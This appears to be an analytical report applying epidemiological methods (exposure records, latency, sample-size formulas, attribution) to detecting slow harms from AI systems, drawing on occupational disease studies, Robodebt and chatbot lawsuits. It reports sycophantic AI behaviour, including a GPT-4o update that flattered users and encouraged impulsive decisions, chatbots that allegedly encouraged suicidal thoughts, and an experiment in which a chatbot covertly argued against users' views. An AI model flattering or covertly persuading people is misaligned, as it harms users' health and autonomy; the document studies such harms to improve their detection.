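Most proposals for detecting harm from AI resemble voluntary drug safety reporting, but without the linked health records. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems, covering drugs, vaccines, aviation, vehicles, computer security and AI, and recommend a similar system for AI, with two tiers. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other businesses could report milder ones voluntarily. Protection from legal liability would encourage honest reports, as it does for pilots who report near misses to NASA.

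Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow set of events, namely safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a system and security breaches. This makes sense for an agency with few staff, because vague criteria could overwhelm it with trivial reports. But most of these events are likely to be sudden. A gradual loss of skill would fall into the voluntary tier, if anyone reported it at all. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reporting works only if people can recognise a reportable event, and that regulators would also need figures on use.

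Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when the reports met an agreed condition. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a charity. One hospital system has collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments, and grouped them to look for recurring errors that might endanger patients. The existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they can't be used to track problems with one product over time. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of the kind they propose in mainstream use.

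Informal reporting can work well when a harm appears quickly. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed severe delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered those accounts, but they did not lead to a comparable public response.

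Latency is only one possible reason for the difference. The agreeable update affected almost everyone at once, produced funny screenshots and was easy to fix, whereas the delusions affected fewer people and had no single update to reverse. Dai and colleagues also suspect that Twitter, with its likes and reposts, combined individual complaints more effectively than Reddit did. Either way, a harm that takes weeks to develop and differs from person to person is unlikely to go viral.

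A formal system could collect reports of such harms directly. The report form that Dai and colleagues outline could cover a series of conversations as well as a single answer, for instance when someone notices that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. Someone would still have to connect the harm to the chatbot, and Dai and colleagues warn that organised groups might flood the system with complaints while many of the people affected never hear of it. An outside administrator could also run out of money, and a developer running the system could keep the findings to itself.

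Even a well-run system of this kind would support only some of the methods used for drugs. Disproportionality analysis needs one database that covers many products and uses the same terms for the same outcomes. The sequential test on incoming reports needs data on the make-up of the exposed population. Dai, Gradu and colleagues showed on mortgage data that their test could pick out groups already known to suffer discrimination. A bank has a list of its loan applicants, but a chatbot company may not know its users' ages or occupations. Weibull tests, self-controlled series and lagged cohorts need the dates when each person started using the system and when that person came to harm. For drugs, a British family doctor's files often hold both the prescription and the diagnosis. With AI, the developer may know when an account was opened, but only a clinic, an employer or the user is likely to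 know when the harm began.

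## Exposure: why a lost record can hide a harm

Doctors might record 50,000 new cases of a disorder in a year, but researchers could not tell from that number alone whether chatbots contributed. They would also need to know how many of the patients used chatbots, and how common use was among similar people who stayed well. An exposure record, which lists only who used which system and version, when, and how much, would be enough for this comparison. A content log, which contains the inputs and outputs, would reveal more about how the harm came about. Studies of occupational disease have mostly relied on the equivalent of exposure records, often very sparse ones that employers or unions had kept for other purposes.

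### Payrolls, union rolls and factory lists

Since the nineteenth century, people had suspected that dye manufacture caused bladder cancer, but they disagreed about which chemical was responsible. *The Role of Cohort Studies in Cancer Epidemiology*, from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, describes how R. A. M. Case and his colleagues investigated this in 1954. They compiled a "nominal roll" of everyone who had worked for at least six months since 1920 at one of 21 British chemical firms and had a documented exposure to one of four suspect chemicals. The roll gave each man's age and the dates of his exposure. They then looked for bladder cancers up to 1952 and found 127 men on the roll whose death certificates mentioned the disease, compared with about four expected from national death rates.

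The roll listed the men by chemical, so it also showed where most of the danger was. There were 26 deaths among men listed under 2-naphthylamine, against 0.3 expected, and four among those listed under aniline, against 0.9 expected.

Other kinds of study would have failed. IARC notes that comparing the country's bladder cancer patients with healthy people would have been uninformative, because so few of the patients had worked in the chemical industry. Following new recruits would have taken too long, because the average induction period for 2-naphthylamine is 16 years, according to Badger's *Miscellaneous Chemical Carcinogens*. Exposure had also fallen by the 1950s, so conditions at that time were a poor guide to what the patients had breathed and touched.

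*Bladder cancer mortality of workers exposed to aromatic amines* (Decarli, 1985) used similar files from a dye factory. The files recorded each man's date of birth, the dates he started and left, his job and the chemicals it involved, and his last known address. These records were enough to trace all but 38 of the 906 men and to count 41 deaths from bladder cancer.

The best surviving list of insulation workers belonged to their trade union. Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964), in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, took the 632 men who were members of two branches in and around New York at the end of 1942, including those who later left the trade, and traced them for 20 years. They counted each man only from 20 years after his first exposure. Multiplying the years of observation at each age by the national death rate for white men gave an expected 6.6 deaths from cancer of the lung or its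 lining, compared with the 45 that occurred.

The union's records contained no dust measurements, and the researchers did not know whether the dead men had smoked. But they calculated that if every man had smoked at least a pack a day, lung cancer deaths would have been about 3.4 times the national rate, and the actual figure was 6.8 times. A study of total deaths that stopped in 1947 would have made the trade look safe, because fewer of the men died in the first five years than expected (28 against 39.7). Men fit enough to insulate pipes in 1942 were healthier than average.

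Government insurance files can replace company lists, with some loss of precision. In Taiwan, *Increased Standardised Incidence Ratio of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma in Taiwanese Asbestos Workers* linked a roster of 389 factories to labour insurance records to form a cohort of 183,560 people. The linked records show where people worked but not whether they handled asbestos, and the roster included firms that had applied to use asbestos but never did. A Korean study, *Standardized Incidence Ratio and Standardized Mortality Ratio of Malignant Mesothelioma*, used employment insurance data covering about 180 million person-years, but more than half the people had joined the scheme after 2011, and average follow-up was only eight or nine years. Because mesothelioma has a long latency, many patients probably held the job that caused it before the database began.

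### Estimating exposure from a job title

Researchers use a job-exposure matrix to estimate exposure from a list of jobs. The matrix is a table that gives each job title a probability or level of exposure to a hazard. According to *Job-Exposure Matrix*, researchers usually fill in the table from expert judgement, workers' own reports, measurements, or a mixture of these.

Doll (2001), in *Cohort studies*, describes a study of whether the magnetic fields around electrical equipment caused cancer among 223,000 men at three French and Canadian power companies. The researchers had about 2,000 current employees wear meters for a working week, then averaged the readings within groups of similar jobs. To estimate each man's exposure, they multiplied the average for each job he had held by the years he spent in it. Reconstructing everyone's job history would have been impracticable, so they did it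 only for the men who had developed cancer and a random selection of comparable colleagues, about 11,000 in all. They could choose the sample fairly because they had a basic list of the whole workforce, which is one argument for keeping basic records of everyone for longer than detailed ones.

A matrix assigns the same exposure to everyone with the same job title. *Constructing and validating an occupational job strain index* warns that this may obscure differences between individuals, especially where people in one occupation have different tasks or where work has become digital. The problem would be severe in a matrix for AI, since one accountant may use an assistant all day while another never does. Such errors can hide real effects. *Evaluation of the Validity of Job Exposure Matrix for Psychosocial Factors* used a matrix and found no link between stressful working conditions and either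 depression or low back pain, although earlier research had established one. After correcting for misclassified exposure, it found most of the expected links.

### Lists with parts missing

*Insights from Epidemiology into Dichloromethane and Cancer Risk* (Cooper, Scott and Bale, 2011) reviewed studies of a solvent used in paint strippers and in making synthetic fibres. One Maryland fibre plant started production in 1955, but so many personnel records were missing that researchers could begin their study only with the workforce of 1970. The study therefore missed anyone who had fallen ill and left in the first 15 years. At a South Carolina plant, detailed work histories survived for only 37% of the workers.

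A study can also lose its records after it has begun. *Meta-Analysis of Cardiac Mortality in Three Cohorts of Carbon Black Production Workers* (Morfeld, Mundt and colleagues, 2016) combined American, British and German studies of workers who made carbon black, a powder used in tyres. The American study followed deaths until 2011 and the British until 2009, but the German follow-up of 1,535 workers stopped at 1998. It could not resume because the state data protection officer destroyed the files that identified the workers in September 2009. The reason given was that the study had achieved its aim with papers published in 2006. The exposure estimates survived, but nobody could connect them with later deaths. The combined study found no overall increase in deaths from heart disease, so there is no sign that the loss hid an epidemic. But the German study could follow a man hired in 1990 for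 eight years at most.

### How many people a study needs

Poor exposure records matter most when the increase in risk is small. Suppose researchers compare equal groups of exposed and unexposed people, want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₀ × (1 − p₀) + p₁ × (1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

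Here p₀ is the risk without the exposure and p₁ is the risk with it. The difference between them is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number needed. The table applies the formula to a rare harm whose risk doubles and a common one whose risk rises by a tenth. It then repeats each calculation assuming that 60% of the people recorded as unexposed had been exposed.

| Harm | Risk in the "unexposed" group | Risk in the exposed group | People needed per group |
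|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, accurate records | 1 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| Rare, 60% misrecorded | 1.6 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | 1.77 million |
| Common, accurate records | 5% | 5.5% | 31,000 |
| Common, 60% misrecorded | 5.3% | 5.5% | 200,000 |

Even with accurate records, a small bias can imitate the whole effect of the common harm, although that harm looks much easier to study than the rare one. The exposure adds 50 cases of the common harm per 10,000 people, compared with one case of the rare harm. Suppose that poor sleep doubles the risk of the common harm, and that 30% of chatbot users sleep badly compared with 18% of other people. Users would then have about 10% more cases even if chatbots were harmless, and a larger study would only estimate that false effect more precisely. The same bias could not imitate the doubling of the rare harm unless every user slept badly and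 no non-user did. Selikoff and his colleagues could dismiss smoking as the explanation on similar grounds because the excess they had found was so large, but a 10% increase is too small to support that argument.

When exposed people are misrecorded as unexposed, the supposedly unexposed group becomes a mixture in which 40% have a risk of 5% and 60% have a risk of 5.5%, for an average of 5.3%. The visible difference between the groups falls from 0.5 percentage points to 0.2, which a study of 31,000 people per group would probably miss.

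Deleting records could produce an error rate of 60%. If a company erases account data a year after a customer leaves, and researchers treat anyone without an account as unexposed, they will count most former users as people who never used the product. If many people try the product and drop it, former users could easily outnumber people who never used it. A delayed harm may also be appearing in these former users. Researchers who know about the deletion can exclude everyone whose history is uncertain, but this leaves a smaller and possibly less typical comparison group.

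Asking people what they used years ago can create a false effect as well as hide a real one. IARC gives an example with five levels of exposure, from none to very high, in which patients and healthy people had the same true exposures. Both groups make honest mistakes, but the patients have thought harder about their past and make half as many. Few people were truly unexposed, and some people at the next level up wrongly report no exposure, which enlarges the unexposed group more among the healthy than among the patients. Patients therefore appear to have 37% higher odds of having been exposed, although the exposure does nothing. The accuracy of a record made at the time would not depend on who later fell ill.

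### When almost everyone is exposed

Case and Selikoff could use national death rates for comparison because very few people worked in dye-making or pipe insulation. If most of a population is exposed, its national rates already include the harm. A cause that everyone shares can account for most cases of a disease without explaining why some people get it and others don't. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in a 1984 lecture, studies comparing individuals would find only the inherited differences that make some smokers more vulnerable, and lung cancer would look like a genetic disease.

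AI use in the United States is heading that way. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that weekly users of conversational AI there rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. That is about 70% of the population, although the method may count a person twice if they use two services. The paper also cites a spring 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. People who say they never use AI may still be exposed to it when they read Gemini's answers in Google search results or depend on colleagues who use AI.

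A study needs more people when non-users are scarce. If 95% of people are exposed, detecting the increase from 5% to 5.5% takes about 16,000 non-users and 300,000 users, roughly five times as many people in total as with equal groups. A national health database could supply them. Differences between users and non-users are a harder problem. The few people in a profession who still avoid AI may be older, poorer or more sceptical than their colleagues, and any of these could affect the outcome more than the AI does.

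Even if everyone is exposed, researchers can compare heavy users with light ones, but only if someone recorded how much each person used AI. If light users have half the added risk of heavy users, the difference in the common harm shrinks to 0.25 percentage points and the study needs about 128,000 people in each group. Heavy use could also result from unhappiness rather than cause it.

Comparing users of different versions of a product is cleaner, especially if the developer gives an update to a randomly chosen half of its users some months before the rest, because the two groups should then be alike in other respects. But they use different versions only until the second half receives the update, so this comparison suits harms that appear quickly. If a harm builds up over years, both groups would have nearly the same history of use. Some users also choose a version other than the default,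 so the date alone will not always identify which version they used.

Start dates can reveal a harm before anyone knows its mechanism. Doll recounts Austin Bradford Hill's study of about 1,000 workers and pensioners from a nickel refinery. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 died of lung cancer and 11 of nasal cancer, when at most about one death from each was expected. The refinery had changed its process in 1923, and the men who joined after that had no nasal cancers and no excess of lung cancer. This was evidence against the old process, even though nobody had identified the responsible substance. But by 1938 the newer men had had at most 15 years to develop a tumour, so judging from those years alone, latency could have explained some of the difference. Comparing an office that adopted an AI system in 2024 with one that waited until 2027 would present the same problem, because harms would have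 had less time to appear in the second office.

Comparing regions can reveal a harm when everyone within a region has the same exposure. Rose's example was soft drinking water, which some researchers suspected of contributing to heart disease. Across Britain, towns with softer water had higher death rates, but within Scotland, where all the water was soft, local death rates were unrelated to how soft it was. Countries that restrict an AI product or receive it late could provide a similar contrast, but they also differ in income, schooling and medical care. IARC gives such comparisons little weight as evidence of cause and regards them mainly as a source of ideas to test in studies of individuals.

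### Dividing harm by use

Researchers without a list of users can still estimate total use and divide the amount of harm by that estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used this method for its finding on self-harm and conversational AI. It looked at conversations in which Americans sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a harmful event when the AI encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them, whether or not the person was later injured.

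News reports were a poor basis for the count. The AI Incident Database, which collects such reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful events in those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries summarised large numbers of cases.

The paper therefore built its main estimate from figures on use. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to all American users of conversational AI gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's published test results for successive models to estimate that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

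| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper classes this pattern, in which harm per use falls while use grows, as "mitigating". Its other categories are "escalating" (harm per use is rising and use is not falling), "concentrating" (harm per use is rising but use is falling) and "receding" (neither is rising). After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the researchers put the probability of "mitigating" at 58.6%, "escalating" at 9.8% and "unclassifiable" at 31.6%.

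The annual totals hide the fact that total harm, as well as harm per use, had started falling by the end of the period. On the same inputs, harmful conversations fell from roughly 260,000 in December 2024 to about 130,000 in December 2025. However, the evidence for the improvement per use comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used conversations chosen to be difficult, which probably makes the absolute numbers too high, and the researchers had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Companion apps popular with teenagers may not have improved at all, and an average dominated by ChatGPT would hide that.

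It can also be hard to decide what to count as exposure. The paper could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using the broad population at risk. Nobody knows how many people criminals tried to deceive, because people rarely report failed attempts.

Delay also makes it misleading to divide a year's cases by the same year's users. This problem does not arise in the self-harm example, because a harmful reply occurs during the conversation. Suppose a product has 4 million users in its first year, 12 million in its second and 13 million in its third, and that a year's use harms one user in 1,000 a year later. There will be 4,000 cases in the second year and 12,000 in the third. Dividing each year's cases by that year's users gives a rate that rises from 0.33 to 0.92 per 1,000. An analyst would class the harm as escalating, although the risk to each user never changed. Dividing by the previous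 year's users gives the correct rate of one in 1,000 both times, but the analyst can do this only if they know how long the delay is and somebody has kept the earlier user figures.

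## How long AI harms have taken to surface so far

Few cases of harm from AI have a reliable date for every step from first use to an official finding. The table covers six that come close. Two are government systems older than today's chatbots, and one of those, Australia's Robodebt, was automated but used no machine learning.

| Case | System in use from | First known harm | First public report | Official finding |
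|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Unknown | By 27 April 2025 | None |
| Sewell Setzer and Character.AI | 2022 (he began in April 2023) | Death in February 2024 | October 2024 | None (case settled) |
| Adam Raine and ChatGPT | 2022 (he began in September 2024) | Death in April 2025 | August 2025 | None so far |
| AI in Polish colonoscopy clinics | Late 2021 | Within three months, if AI was the cause | August 2025 | None |
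| Robodebt | 2015 (automated from July 2016) | First wrong debts, 2015–16 | December 2016 | November 2019 |
| Dutch childcare-benefits risk model | 2013 | 2014, in a related fraud case | August 2017, in the same fraud case | July 2020 |

### An update withdrawn within days

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday, user feedback and internal data had shown staff that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

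ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and anyone who had used it the week before could notice the change in the model's behaviour. But OpenAI's account includes no follow-up of people who received bad advice during those days, so it doesn't show how many were harmed, or when.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the update's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. The user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, all of which can improve when a model tells people what they want to hear. A harm that takes a year to develop would be even less likely to show up in such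 a trial.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, so the delay of a few days is how long people took to notice a sudden increase. Milder sycophancy could have gone on for months without attracting much attention.

### Deaths after months of conversation

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. During 2023 he left his basketball team, his grades fell and he shut himself in his room. His family found him a tutor and a therapist, but they did not connect his problems with an app. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that his mother, Megan Garcia, discovered his relationship with a chatbot character only after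 he died.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT in September 2024, according to his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Raine and Raine, 2025). His parents allege that he discussed suicide with the chatbot for months before he died on 11 April 2025 (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025), two weeks before the sycophantic update. The family's lawyer said that they had learned of ChatGPT's role "only by chance" (CafeMom, *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide*, 2025).

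Setzer died ten months after his first use and Raine seven months after his. Strict latency, the time from first use to the onset of harm, would be shorter because each boy's distress began before his death. The public learned of the cases when the parents sued, about eight months after Setzer's death and four and a half months after Raine's.

These details come mostly from the families and their lawyers, and do not establish that a chatbot caused either death. Teenagers also die by suicide without using a chatbot, and one already in distress may turn to a chatbot for company.

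Both families suspected the chatbot because they found the conversations afterwards. Without those content logs, the deaths would probably have looked like other teenage suicides. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the later case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, a count that would be impossible without the text. Deaths that left no surviving conversation are largely missing from the public record, and nobody knows how many there are.

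As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) traces the Garcia case through the court files. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia formally dropped the case on 15 October. Three other families' suits against Character.AI ended the same month. Three and a half years after Setzer first used the app, there is no official finding on his death, and there may never be one.

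Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had faced significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits. Many people with asbestos diseases found that their employer had closed in the decades since they worked there, but an AI company can be in financial trouble within four years of launching its product.

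Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states announced lawsuits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones.

### Two government systems

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no payslips, the system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits while unemployed in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme would then demand repayment of benefits the person had been entitled to.

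People noticed quickly because each received a demand for money. The government automated the process in July 2016, and by December newspapers were reporting wrong debts. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, and the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. On 27 November 2019, with the government's agreement, the Federal Court declared a debt of this kind invalid. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law.

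The first public reports came about five months after automation, and the court's declaration came almost three years after that. As with asbestos and the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, officials resisted complaints long after people had made them. Robodebt also harmed people who lacked records. The system asked for payslips from several years earlier, which many people no longer had, and used the average when payslips were missing.

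The Dutch tax authority's model was harder for the people affected to see. From 2013 the authority used software that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for checking. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Neither the official nor the parents learned why the software had chosen a case. Parents whose paperwork was incomplete could lose the whole benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros.

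In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped in 2014. A fraud team had targeted those families because they used the same childminding agency, so this first report was about the wider affair, not the model. The Dutch data protection authority examined the model and ruled in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the government resigned in January 2021.

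The finding about the model came seven years after its introduction, compared with a little over three years for the automated version of Robodebt. Australians could check a repayment demand against their own earnings. Dutch parents could see that the authority had stopped their benefit, but would have needed to compare many families' scores to suspect the model. It is hard to say how much of the injustice the model caused, because a strict law and the fraud team's methods caused much of it.

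### Harms found in existing records

Researchers found the possible loss of skill among Polish colonoscopists through clinic records, without relying on complaints. A patient can't tell that a doctor has missed a growth, and a doctor who finds slightly fewer than before may not notice either. The four clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021. Budzyń and colleagues later compared the clinics' records of 795 colonoscopies from before the change with 648 from after it, and found the six-point fall in the doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate.

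The fall occurred within three months of the clinics adopting the technology, but the paper came out in August 2025, more than three and a half years after adoption, so almost all of the delay came after the fall. Researchers could study it afterwards because the clinics had kept the date and result of each procedure and could tell which ones had used AI. The researchers did not need a log of every image the software had analysed.

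The old records could not establish what caused the Polish decline, because the study had no comparison group of clinics that did not use AI. The Norwegian trial leaves doubt about whether the decline was real. If it was, some of its consequences have yet to appear, because an adenoma that a doctor misses can take many years to become cancer.

The evidence so far shows that faults in AI-written code last, but not how long they go unnoticed. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues counted the faults that were still in the latest version of the software, but developers may have known about some of them and decided to leave them. Measuring the time unnoticed would require the date of the change that introduced the fault, the date somebody first reported it, and evidence that an AI tool wrote the code. Records of software changes should make faults easier to date, because they usually include the first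 date and often the second. They may not show whether an AI tool wrote the code, because these tools do not always leave a signature.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Gradual exposure does not necessarily do much harm. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

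Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes toward a policy by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. People using a chatbot for their own purposes may seldom raise a given policy, which limits how often the chatbot can argue about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to an openly persuasive conversation, probably overstate the danger to democracy.

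The result is good evidence that small nudges don't necessarily build up into a large change within a couple of months. It is stronger evidence than most studies of slow AI harm provide, because people were randomly assigned to receive the covert version. The experiment doesn't show what would happen over five years. If the effect grew at the same pace, it would reach about 6.5 points after one year, but people might equally forget the arguments or learn to ignore them.

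A one-percentage-point effect would still matter if it reached enough people. Among 100 million users, it would change a million answers to the policy question. It would also be very hard to detect without an experiment. By the formula for comparing two groups, a simple survey would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 51%.

### What incident databases capture

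AI incident databases are the main attempt to collect many kinds of cases in one place. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit incidents, mostly from the news. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* puts the figure at more than 1,600 a year later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to search international news and has catalogued more than 17,000 incidents and hazards. Williams and Scurrell cite yearly totals from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. AI use grew quickly in those years, so the rise does not show that AI became more dangerous to each user.

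*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Incident Database to measure how long two kinds of incident took to reach the news.

| | Self-driving vehicles | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| News reports | 565 | 1,114 |
| Mean delay | 170 days | 17 days (since 2021) |
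| Median delay | About 17 days (from the fitted curve) | 1 day (since 2021) |

The mean delay for self-driving vehicles is higher than the median because some reports appeared very late. Abraham and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to the delays, and its parameters imply that about half of the reports appeared within 17 days and roughly one in eight took more than a year. Some of the late reports may be further stories about crashes that were already known, since there were more than seven reports per incident.

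Deepfake incidents from before 2019 were often discovered several years later. The median delay for recent cases is one day, partly because reporting is faster and partly because of right truncation: the data end in September 2025, so they leave out incidents that had not surfaced by then.

Abraham and colleagues also treated any delay of more than five years as invalid. Excluding these records, along with those in which the report appeared to precede the incident, typically removed 8% to 13% of the total. The five-year rule is a reasonable way to catch mistyped dates, but it would also exclude any real harm with a longer delay. The same rule applied to drugs would have excluded the cancers linked to diethylstilbestrol, which appeared more than five years after exposure.

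A car crash happens at a particular moment, and a deepfake usually starts to circulate on a particular day. The delays measured here run from that event to a news report, so they include no latency. They are weak evidence about harms that build up over years and have no obvious date of onset.

The databases also miss many harms, even sudden and visible ones. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which chance could explain.

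Abraham and colleagues then used each series separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The mismatch arises partly because the sources count different things. The news-based series covers other states and includes Tesla's driver-assistance software, while the California reports include minor bumps that no journalist would cover. But one case suggests that the amount of news coverage can also distort the trend. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, yet risk appeared to rise in the news-based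 series because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

Social media contains far more reports of AI harm than the databases. *Move Fast and Mend Things* used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and classed 575,000 of them as describing harm from AI. These included complaints that databases of news stories would rarely hold, such as grief after a company discontinued an AI companion and trouble at work after an employer adopted AI too early. When the researchers checked a sample of the selected posts, 70% did describe AI harm, so the true total may be nearer 400,000. The selection also includes posts about harms that people feared but had not suffered. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and posts seldom give the date a problem began.

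### Why slow harms could still be common

The known chatbot cases have short latencies, but chatbots have not been in wide use long enough to produce many cases with long ones. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so its earliest users have had it for about four years. For the invented harm with a mean latency of ten years, only 19% of eventual cases would have appeared by now among people who started on the first day, and only 6% among those who started two years ago. Rapid growth in use makes short latencies even more common among the known cases.

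Drugs are a rough comparison. Among those launched after 1960 and later withdrawn because of a harmful reaction, half had been on sale for at least four years before the first published report of that reaction. If chatbots followed the same pattern, many of their serious harms would still be unreported.

Suppose the invented harm will eventually affect one in 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users, and 5% of those cases have appeared so far, as they would if use had been doubling every year. The chatbot would already have harmed 5,000 people. If one in 1,000 of them connected the harm with the chatbot, and one in ten of those reached a journalist, the expected number of news reports would be 0.5, with a 61% chance of none. Both reporting fractions are guesses, but Setzer's family watched him decline for months without suspecting a chatbot, and a gradual loss of skill or confidence would be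 even harder to connect with one.

Journalists need an event and usually a person willing to talk about it. A death, a crash or a wrong debt provides both. If doctors across a country found slightly fewer growths each year, there might be no event to report and no patient who knew a growth had been missed. Abraham and colleagues therefore define the phase when a database holds no incidents as an absence of evidence, which may be due to poor detection.

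Developers and the organisations that use their systems could look for such harms themselves, but many do not. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2026 finding that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring once in use. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they were running.

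## Attribution: from a suspected link to a proven cause and a responsible party

Attribution requires establishing whether an exposure can cause a harm, whether it did so in a particular case, and who is responsible. Researchers usually establish that an exposure can cause a harm by comparing groups of people. Whether it did so in a particular case depends on what happened to that person, and responsibility depends on who made, supplied, changed or operated the product. A claim can fail on any of the three. Many women with cancers linked to diethylstilbestrol (DES) could show that the drug causes such cancers and that their mothers had taken it, but they lost in court because they could not name the company that made the tablets.

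### Can the exposure cause the harm?

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) defines an effect as the difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened without the exposure. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a chatbot over the same year, so researchers compare users with non-users. The comparison is fair only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that without the chatbot, the users would have fared the same as the non-users.

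Chatbot users and non-users are not exchangeable if lonely people seek out chatbots. Suppose 2,000 people in a town of 10,000 are lonely, and a companion chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use it, half of its 1,600 users will be lonely, compared with 14% of the 8,400 non-users. Users will be 3.5 times as likely to be lonely because lonely people were more likely to start using it.

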